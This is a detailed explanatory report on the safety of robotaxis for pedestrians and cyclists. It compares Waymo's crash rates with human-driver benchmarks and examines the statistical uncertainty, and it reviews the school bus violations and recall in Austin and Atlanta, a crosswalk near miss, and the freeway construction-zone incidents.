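NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into how the system copes with glare, fog and airborne dust, after four crashes in poor visibility, including this one. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The main issue is whether the software recognises when its cameras can no longer see well enough and warns the driver in time to react. The case has little bearing on robotaxis, which have no driver to warn and would have to slow down or stop by themselves in the same glare.

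### The situations that recur

The clearest pattern in these cases is that the car could not detect the person until the last moment. The girl in Santa Monica and the cyclist in San Francisco were both behind large vehicles, and the software seems to have reacted quickly once each came into view. Better sensors and faster braking help only from that point, so until then only a lower speed or more room can protect the person.

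Collisions with opening doors need a different remedy, because where the car stops matters more than any emergency manoeuvre. In poor visibility, the car needs to estimate how far its sensors can detect hazards and drive accordingly. After an earlier collision, it may have to respond to a person lying on the road or a car crossing the centre line. Two of these problems occurred together in Rimrock, where Story was on the road because of the first collision and the glare that had caused it remained.

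All of these are situational failures, or situations in which no driver could have done much. The published accounts don't describe any of the cars steering towards someone or speeding up to hit them, and in Santa Monica and at the four-way stop the cars braked hard. The information about the braking comes mostly from Waymo, although the NTSB's video evidence supports it in Santa Monica.

The harm may still fall unevenly. Children are most likely to run out between cars at a school, and cyclists ride past the doors of parked cars. Size could also matter, since an ordinary car hides a child more completely than an adult. Size probably made little difference in Santa Monica, because a Chevrolet Suburban is more than six feet tall and would have hidden most adults too. The reports record whether the person was a pedestrian or a cyclist, and sometimes their age, but not skin colour, clothing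 or anything else that might have affected how soon the car detected them.

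## Crash rates with pedestrians and cyclists compared with human drivers

Investigations explain how an automated car came to hit someone, but comparing how often automated cars and human drivers hit people requires crash rates. Researchers calculate a fleet's rate by dividing its crashes by the miles it has driven. They then divide that rate by a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas, to get a rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means the fleet crashes as often per mile as human drivers, and 0.5 means half as often.

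Crash rates are calculated from crash counts and miles driven, but the figures for automated cars and human drivers are often not comparable. Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo because other American operators publish little or nothing about their mileage.

### Making the comparison fair

Differences in reporting rules can badly distort the comparison. California required operators of automated test cars to report property damage of any amount, whereas human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds $1,000. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) calculated that the test cars had driven 42,017 miles per crash and conventional cars about 500,000, which made the test cars' apparent crash rate twelve times as high.

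Until June 2025, the federal Standing General Order required companies to report many minor contacts. An amendment then brought its thresholds closer to those for police reports. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles and objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, but some of that drop may come from the amendment rather than safer driving.

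NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police. To correct for this, Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. The 32% is a national average for all injury crashes, so it may be wrong for a particular city or for crashes with pedestrians.

The comparison also has to use similar streets, because a car meets far more people per mile in central San Francisco than in a Phoenix suburb. Waymo leaves freeways out of its benchmark, uses records only from the counties it serves, and weights each district by how much Waymo's cars drive there. It can't match the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a fleet that drives a lot then faces more danger than its benchmark reflects.

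Comparing human drivers' crash rate with a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate is a mistake. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a robotaxi company counts only its own car. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash rate as the benchmark would make a robotaxi fleet look much worse than it is. The choice of benchmark matters less for pedestrians, since most crashes with them involve a single car.

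Empty trips make robotaxis look safer in injury figures, because there are no occupants to hurt. This hardly affects the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, but empty trips do add traffic. If Waymo's cars injure pedestrians at 7% of the human rate, as the company's figures suggest, they would have to drive more than 13 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before pedestrian injuries rose overall.

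The main comparisons also include crashes regardless of fault, even those in which a person ran into the robotaxi. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that were not touched. Neither Waymo's total nor the human benchmark would therefore include a cyclist who fell while swerving to avoid a car without touching it.

### Waymo's own figures

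By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Seven of its crashes had injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance (93% fewer), and nine had injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected (86% fewer). Three months earlier, after just over 220 million miles, the reductions were 93% and 84%, according to Waymo (2026).

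Only single-vehicle crashes and collisions between vehicles at intersections showed larger reductions than pedestrian crashes. Rear-end injury crashes fell by just 48%, probably because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. Waymo groups secondary crashes separately, so the seven may leave out people thrown into a Waymo by another vehicle.

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles and divided crashes into eleven types. It also found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Its lead author, Kris Kusano, oversees safety data research at Waymo, so the company is in effect evaluating its own safety record. But Waymo publishes its mileage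 and a list of the crashes it counted, which others can check against the federal reports. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quoted in its June announcement, thought that the similar results across cities strengthened the conclusions.

In these figures, an "injury" to a pedestrian or cyclist can be anything from a scrape to a death. Waymo's published summary doesn't divide serious injuries by type of road user, but the total works out at three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, against about 58 expected. So at most three of the pedestrian and cyclist crashes were serious, unless there were others among the cases for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report.

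### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, used a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name.

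They started with 1,692 federal records. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving, incidents that were not really crashes, and two with too little information, which left 736. They judged 159 of these to be police-reportable crashes, including doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time, and its crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas.

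Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, and three involved a cyclist. At the human crash rates in the study, drivers would have had about 4.2 crashes with pedestrians and 2.5 with cyclists over the same distance. The table shows these results alongside Waymo's.

| Source | Road user | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
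| Waymo, to June 2026 | Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The last column gives the range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with each count. Human drivers have so many crashes that their rate adds almost no uncertainty, so the width of the range depends on *n*, the number of Waymo crashes. To a good approximation, the interval runs from

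ratio ÷ *e*^(1.96/√*n*) to ratio × *e*^(1.96/√*n*)

This formula reproduces the intervals that Teoh and colleagues published, and the table also applies it to Waymo's counts. With one crash, the factor is about 7, so the top of the range is roughly 50 times the bottom. With nine crashes, the factor is just under 2. The formula accounts only for chance, not for error from a badly chosen benchmark.

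On its own, the single pedestrian crash in the study is compatible with Waymo being anywhere from far safer than human drivers to 69% more dangerous. The ratio of 1.19 for cyclists doesn't show that Waymo is worse than human drivers, since the true figure could be well under half the human rate or more than three times it. But the two sources' intervals for cyclists don't overlap, so chance does not easily explain their disagreement.

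### Why the sources disagree about cyclists

The biggest difference is in the human benchmarks. Human drivers had 0.05 cyclist crashes per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' data, while Waymo's human benchmark is 0.24, nearly five times as high. Waymo's benchmark for pedestrian crashes is about four times as high. This is surprising at first, because Waymo counts only injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues count all police-reported crashes.

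Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises its benchmark by only 47%. The benchmarks for all injury crashes, given here per million miles, suggest a source for much of the remaining difference.

| Area | Teoh and colleagues | The same, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
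| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area there, including Oakland and surrounding places, although Waymo drove mainly in the city itself during those years. They also combined the areas in proportion to how much humans drive in each. San Francisco had 32% of Waymo's miles in the study but only 12% of the human miles, so the benchmark for cyclists mostly reflects Phoenix and Los Angeles.

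Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same districts, which is better in principle but makes the overall result depend heavily on San Francisco. The city accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and 54% of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over its total mileage. If the human crash rate used as the benchmark there is too high, the reductions Waymo reports are too large. Waymo publishes the human crash counts and mileage for each small area, so outsiders can check the benchmark.

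The results depend heavily on which benchmark is used. Waymo's benchmark would predict about 12 cyclist crashes where Teoh and colleagues counted three, a ratio of 0.25. Teoh and colleagues' benchmark would predict about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had seven pedestrian crashes and nine cyclist crashes, which would give ratios of 0.31 (interval 0.15 to 0.64) and 0.66 (interval 0.34 to 1.26). These comparisons are rough because they mix injury crashes with police-reported ones. Still, Waymo's pedestrian result remains clearly better than human drivers' even against a benchmark that is probably too low for its streets, while its cyclist result is no longer clearly better.

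The count of Waymo's crashes also depends partly on judgement. Teoh and colleagues reviewed accounts of 39 crashes, across all companies, in which an automated car and a pedestrian made contact, and judged 33 too minor for a police report. They may well be right, since human drivers rarely report a light brush with someone who walks away. But if they had judged three more of Waymo's driverless cases serious enough to report, the total would have been four, against 4.2 expected, and the apparent advantage would have almost disappeared.

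In the same data, the researchers thought the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in three of the five police-reportable crashes with cyclists across all companies, compared with 23 (14%) of all 159 crashes. Five crashes are far too few to establish that the cars handle cyclists badly, but they are a reason for later studies to analyse cyclists separately from pedestrians.

Neither comparison shows how safe the cars are relative to a good driver, because the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Researchers can use it to judge whether replacing today's drivers with Waymos would reduce crashes, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. To make that comparison, they would need to know how many miles such people drive, which nobody records.

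### How little a count of zero deaths proves

Waymo says it combines deaths with serious injuries because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths alone. A rough calculation supports this. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes of all kinds over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven.

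The study doesn't give the share of these crashes that killed a pedestrian. If it was a third, human drivers would have killed about two pedestrians over Waymo's distance. A fleet that averages λ deaths has an *e*^(−λ) chance of having none, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 14% chance of no pedestrian deaths over that distance. If the share was half, human drivers would have killed about three pedestrians, and the chance would be 5%.

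Zero deaths is good evidence of a lower rate, by the usual 95% standard, once human drivers would have caused at least three over the same distance. Assuming a third, that distance is about 400 million miles. Waymo would reach it in early 2027 at four million miles a week, roughly its pace in spring 2026.

People also have to agree on which deaths to count. The Los Angeles Times listed three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. One was a pile-up of at least five vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. In another, in Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. The third killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026. Police said a car hit the man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

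A count that ignores fault has to include the Dallas death, because a human driver in the Waymo's place would normally appear in police records. The death falls outside the 271.3 million miles, which end in June and don't cover Dallas. Including it would change little, since one death where human drivers would have caused two could also easily be due to chance.

The San Francisco and Arizona crashes happened within those miles. If they were the only fatal ones, Waymo had two where human drivers would have had six. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This suggests, only tentatively, that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes overall, and neither crash killed a pedestrian.

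### Crash types across all companies

Calculating crash rates requires mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead examines the types of crashes automated cars have, so it can cover every company that files federal reports. Jang used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the types that federal statisticians use for human drivers. The full collection has 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026, but comparable data on human drivers end in 2024, so the comparison uses only 828 of them.

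Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes that involved turning across another vehicle's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on how strictly Jang defined a serious crash. For crashes involving no other road user, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind.

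This evidence is of little use for judging the risk to pedestrians, because Jang's scheme groups them with cyclists, scooter riders and animals, and the study gives no result for that group. Shares of crashes can also mislead. If a fleet halved every kind of crash except those with pedestrians, pedestrians would make up a larger share of its crashes without being in any more danger.

In Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, pedestrian crashes make up 9% of injury crashes, compared with 4% of Waymo's own. Cyclist crashes make up 6% of injury crashes in the benchmark and 5% of Waymo's. Waymo's reduction in cyclist crashes is therefore only slightly larger than its reduction in injury crashes overall.

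### How companies' wording colours the data

The companies that run the cars supply the crash descriptions in the federal reports, and Jang's study shows that their wording can affect the results. The report form separately records which parts of the vehicles touched. According to that record, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. The AI model, using the companies' descriptions, classified it that way in only seven of them, even though Jang had told it to ignore fault and consider only physical contact. Some of the 19 mismatches may be ordinary errors, but they contributed to an overall bias in the companies' favour. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 4.1% of crashes according to the descriptions, compared with 10.7% according to the contact record.

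The crash descriptions also leave out relevant details. The model judged 18% of crashes in which an airbag went off too minor to report to the police, because the description never mentioned the airbag. It also judged 46% of crashes for which the report named a police agency too minor to report. Jang therefore treats the study's count of police-reportable crashes as a minimum.

Teoh and colleagues relied on the same descriptions, but read them themselves and checked the form for airbags. They believe their method tended to count too many crashes, because police were involved in only 68% of those they judged clearly reportable. But police were also involved in 16% of the much larger number they judged not reportable. Together, these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted. This doesn't undermine the overall 68% reduction,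 but one or two misjudged cases could greatly change the results for pedestrians and cyclists.

Companies also fill in the form differently. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 gives 456 incidents, all but one of them Waymo's. A researcher who used that filter to study driverless cars would unknowingly leave out Cruise's crashes, including the one in which its car dragged a woman in San Francisco.

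Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to keep one record per crash, use the police injury scale, limit how much text companies may black out, and require companies to report their mileage every month. They argue that without such changes, reading crash descriptions by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

Companies are unlikely to volunteer much more. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees of automated-driving companies who work with records of crashes and near misses. The interviewees regarded their companies' safety knowledge as private and as an advantage over competitors. The data can also reveal how a company builds and trains its software. Sandhaus and colleagues note that the datasets available to outsiders usually lack details researchers would need to work out why a crash happened, such as the vehicles' moment-by-moment movements.

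### Other operators

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, because they use different software and sensors. Teoh and colleagues counted two police-reportable pedestrian crashes in about five million miles driven by Cruise's driverless cars. Human drivers would have had 0.4 such crashes over that distance by the study's benchmark, or 1.7 by Waymo's. Cruise's cars may therefore have hit pedestrians nearly five times as often as human drivers by the first benchmark, or about as often by the second. Both estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only two crashes.

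Tesla files federal crash reports, but its cars have driven too few miles without a human monitor to compare their pedestrian crash rate with that of human drivers. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers injure a pedestrian about once every three million miles on Waymo's mix of streets. Tesla had driven one million miles without a monitor by early September 2026. A fleet that matched human drivers would have a 71% chance of injuring no pedestrians over that distance, so either a clean record or a single crash would be weak evidence of how Tesla compares. Customers have driven many more miles using Tesla's Level 2 system, but those miles can't be used instead because the human drivers prevent some of the crashes.

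The Los Angeles Times reported 18 crashes involving Zoox vehicles in California by October 2026, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate because the mileage is missing.

Baidu's cars have driven 390 million kilometres (about 242 million miles) autonomously, nearly as far as Waymo's. That is enough distance for a useful comparison of injury crashes with pedestrians, but Chinese regulators don't routinely publish crash reports.

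### What a crash rate can and cannot test

A low crash rate is good evidence that the overall danger is low. It also counts against the most extreme version of targeting by design, in which a whole fleet is designed to hit pedestrians, because such a fleet would hit a great many of them. But it can't rule out rarer intentional crashes. If someone took over a single car and drove it at a person, that would add one crash to the total, with nothing to distinguish it from the others. A high rate would not show intent either, since poor brakes or a bad detector could also cause it.

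It is even harder to test whether some groups face more risk than others, because the federal reports include so little about the victims. The rate would be the same even if all seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's figures had involved people from one group.

The overall rate limits how much worse any large group can fare with automated cars than with human drivers. Suppose a group makes up a share *q* of the pedestrians human drivers would injure, and the fleet's overall rate ratio is *R*. Even if every person the fleet injured belonged to that group, the group's rate ratio could be at most *R*/*q*. With Waymo's *R* of 0.08, a group that makes up a fifth of the expected victims would have a ratio of at most 0.4, so Waymos would still injure its members less than half as often as human drivers do. For a group that makes up only 5%, the limit is 1.6, so Waymos could injure its members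 more often than human drivers do. These limits double if the true ratio is at the top of its confidence interval.

The comparison is between each group's risk from Waymo cars and its risk from human drivers. A fleet could reduce everyone's risk and still hit members of one group several times as often as everyone else.

Even better records would not soon show whether the cars hit some groups more often than others, because there are so few crashes. Suppose the reports did describe the victims, and one group made up 30% of the pedestrians near the cars. If everyone faced the same risk, about two of seven victims would belong to that group. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least five did. If the cars were twice as likely to hit members of the group, usually only about three of the seven would belong to it, which is too few to rule out equal risk.

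## Observed conduct around school buses, crosswalks and roadworks

Traffic violations are more common than injury crashes, since a car can break a rule that protects pedestrians many times without hitting anyone. The best record of such violations comes from school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, which repeatedly filmed Waymo's cars driving past while the buses were picking up or dropping off children.

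### The Atlanta video

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on the driver's side, is extended. The rule applies to traffic in both directions on a two-lane road without a median, but states differ on wider roads, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Children often cross in front of the bus, where it hides them from passing drivers.

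On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, swung left across the front and drove down the road past the bus's whole left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, then passed the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

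Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign from its angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* It also said the car drove slowly and kept a safe distance from the children. The angle may explain why the car set off, but it is a weaker explanation for why the car kept going after it had rounded the front of the bus and reached the side with the stop arm.

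### What the bus cameras recorded

Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras send footage of suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard the doubtful ones. School district police then decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). This evidence is unusually good because it doesn't depend on Waymo's own account and the same procedure applies to human drivers.

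The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by Waymos that school year when it wrote to the company on November 20, and 24 by mid-January. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations between May 2025 and January 2026. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. In one case a Waymo stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, The Straits Times reported. Children were visible in seven of at least 22 recordings, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026).

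### The fault, and why the whole fleet had it

Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 cars on December 5, 2025. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the fault to two parts of the software that worked badly together.

Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

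A car can normally both stop for a bus and keep out of its way, but beside a stopped school bus the two aims conflict. The software wrongly put getting out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying stopped for the bus. Waymo's update reversed that order.

Waymo installed the August release widely in mid-September, and the first case it knows of occurred on September 22. As in Cruise's recall, every car covered had the defect. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault appears once in every 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus. A commuter with that fault who met one bus on each of 180 school days a year would pass one illegally about every five and a half years, too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. A fleet with 5,000 encounters a week would do it five times a week. Waymo reports "thousands" of encounters a week.

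Repairs can also spread across a fleet faster than thousands of human drivers could be retrained. Waymo updated every affected car between November 5 and November 17, well before it announced the recall.

### The violations that continued

Waymo told the Austin district on November 5 that updates to stop the violations were in place, but the district counted five more in the next two weeks. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, since some cars did not receive them until November 17.

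The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. because of the children. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

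In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. More violations followed on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, all after the last car had received the update. In the December 19 video, an adult and a child cross in front of a Waymo that slows without fully stopping.

The fault behind the recall also explains only part of the earlier record. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, while Austin alone had issued 20 by December 1. Atlanta's count goes back to May, three months before the faulty release. Some of the cars were probably passing buses for other reasons.

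On the morning of January 12, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, which has two through-lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to its remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

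The software behaved correctly until an agent gave it the wrong answer. Operators had assured Senator Markey that their cars would reject unsafe suggestions, but this car had little basis for rejecting the reply, because it had requested help when its software could not reliably determine whether the signals were active. The agent's mistake may not recur, but the same procedure would let one mistaken "No" release any car that sends the same question beside a school bus.

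The agency opened its inquiry on January 23 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, a report by CBS News. It has not yet determined a probable cause.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, since human drivers illegally pass school buses about 42 million times a year nationwide, according to a survey-based estimate that Blad cites.

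Testing Peña's claim requires dividing violations by encounters with stopped school buses. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations to all vehicles when Waymo's total was 24. If both figures cover the same period, Waymo's cars accounted for about one violation in 290. That would be better than the average record only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered one in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but no such figure is public.

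Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, preferred to compare how Waymo and human drivers respond to a fine. About 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, which receives every ticket because it owns every car in its fleet. Still, the cars share software, so the company could correct all of them after one ticket, though doing so took several months and more than one attempt.

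### The recall query of November 2026

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier fix had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Bot Mutiny, reports that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether "most" means a dozen or several hundred. The timing is also hard to interpret because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If 10 incidents happened in those two months and 12 in the next six, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had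 fallen by 60%. NHTSA's finding shows that the fix didn't stop the behaviour, but the fix may still have reduced it.

Waymo's reply concerns citations, and a car can pass a bus without getting one, particularly where buses have no cameras. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. But every school bus in Austin has cameras, and Waymo had been receiving about five citations a month there. At that rate, it would have received around 20 more during the school months between April and early November. If the district was still citing the cars as before and Waymo received none, the cars' conduct in Austin has improved a great deal.

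### Crosswalks

No city has crosswalk cameras equivalent to Austin's bus cameras, and good counts of how often robotaxis yield to pedestrians are hard to find. In December 2024 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler published videos of Waymos failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Videos from one person at one crossing show that this happens, but not whether Waymos do it more often than other traffic.

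Human drivers are an inconsistent benchmark for automated cars because how often they stop for pedestrians depends heavily on the crossing. For *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Unsignalized Crossings* (2006), Kay Fitzpatrick and colleagues had staff step up to crossings around the United States and recorded whether drivers stopped. On average, 17% of drivers stopped at crossings with only prominent signs and markings, compared with more than 90% at crossings with a red signal. A robotaxi that yields half the time would therefore look much safer than human drivers at the first type of crossing and much more dangerous at the second.

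To compare robotaxis and human drivers fairly, researchers could have the same person cross at the same crosswalk in the same way and count how often each kind of car stops. If humans stopped 60% of the time and robotaxis 80%, an observer would need about 80 cars of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Observing that many would take a few days on a busy San Francisco street. Researchers who staged crossings like this have found that human drivers yield less readily to Black pedestrians, and the same method would work on robotaxis.

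Any such count would also go out of date, because companies adjust how their cars drive. Waymo told the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive. There are good reasons to do this, since a timid car blocks traffic and encourages other drivers to cut in. The risk to pedestrians depends on whether the engineers made the cars, for example, pull away faster at a green light or accept a smaller gap in front of someone on foot. Waymo has not published how either change affects yielding.

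### A disputed near miss

On a Friday in late August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. He said a Waymo waiting at a stop sign began to move into the junction as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her pushchair to get between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet away, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley Crosswalk* (Maxwell, 2026). "I think my child could have very easily been killed," he said.

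Waymo answered that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the pushchair in front of it. Fisher recalled that the car was displaying its signal for yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop.

Traffic researchers often judge a near miss by the time to collision, which is the distance to the person divided by the closing speed. Many treat anything under about 1.5 seconds as serious. If the Waymo was moving at 5 mph and braked at 7 metres per second squared to stop 13 feet short, the time to collision was 1.9 seconds when it began braking. At 10 mph, it would have been 1.2 seconds. The same final gap could therefore result from an ordinary stop or a close call, depending on the car's speed, which a bystander running towards a child can hardly judge.

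Waymo has the car's log, which would show that speed and whether the car braked before Fisher moved. A passenger also reported the incident to the company, but because there was no contact, it falls outside the crash reports that NHTSA collects. After the Santa Monica crash, by contrast, federal investigators could obtain video and check at least part of Waymo's account.

The log could not resolve all of Fisher's complaint, which was partly that a car had moved towards a fallen child at all. A driver who can stop in time may still frighten people by setting off. If the car did start while the two were in the crosswalk, its planner may have predicted that they would be clear before it arrived, and the girl's fall would have made that prediction wrong. Waymo said it was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to people on the street.

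### Roadworks on freeways

The fault that led to Waymo's roadworks recall resembles the one with school buses, in that the software could put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and made changes, but on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, or that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

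Waymo updated the cars and began returning them to freeways on June 25. In the autumn, three of them entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and in November another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show that it had an effective fix. The company then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too.

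CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where construction workers were present. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV also said the Burlingame incident put workers at risk. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, but workers could still have been at risk. The DMV has not published how near the cars came to anyone or how fast they were going, so the size of the danger is hard to judge. But cones protect workers only if drivers stay on the right side of them, and the recall filing describes cars driving in construction zones "at speed".

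### Frequent errors, few injuries

A low overall injury rate can hide a serious problem in an uncommon setting. Waymo therefore didn't refute the complaints about school buses when it replied that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Suppose that one in 1,000 pedestrians injured by human drivers is hurt beside a stopped school bus, and that Waymos are ten times as dangerous as human drivers there. Waymo's overall pedestrian injury rate would rise only from 8% to 9% of the human rate.

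The lack of injuries also offers limited reassurance. Austin and Atlanta together had recorded 33 illegal passes by the end of January, and Waymo said that none had led to a collision. With so few passes, the risk of a collision could still be as high as 9% per pass, at 95% confidence. The true risk is surely much lower, since most passes happen when no child is in the road, but it would take thousands of passes without a collision to show that from counts alone.

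The recordings are better evidence on whether the cars target children. The cars passed different buses on different streets in two cities, and in about two-thirds of the Austin recordings no child was visible. A car targeting children would have no reason to pass a bus with no child in view. The fault Waymo described also involves the bus and other priority vehicles, regardless of who is getting on or off.

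Children face most of the danger. One of the Austin school buses that a Waymo passed in January was on a route for students with special needs, some of whom may be slower to get out of the way.

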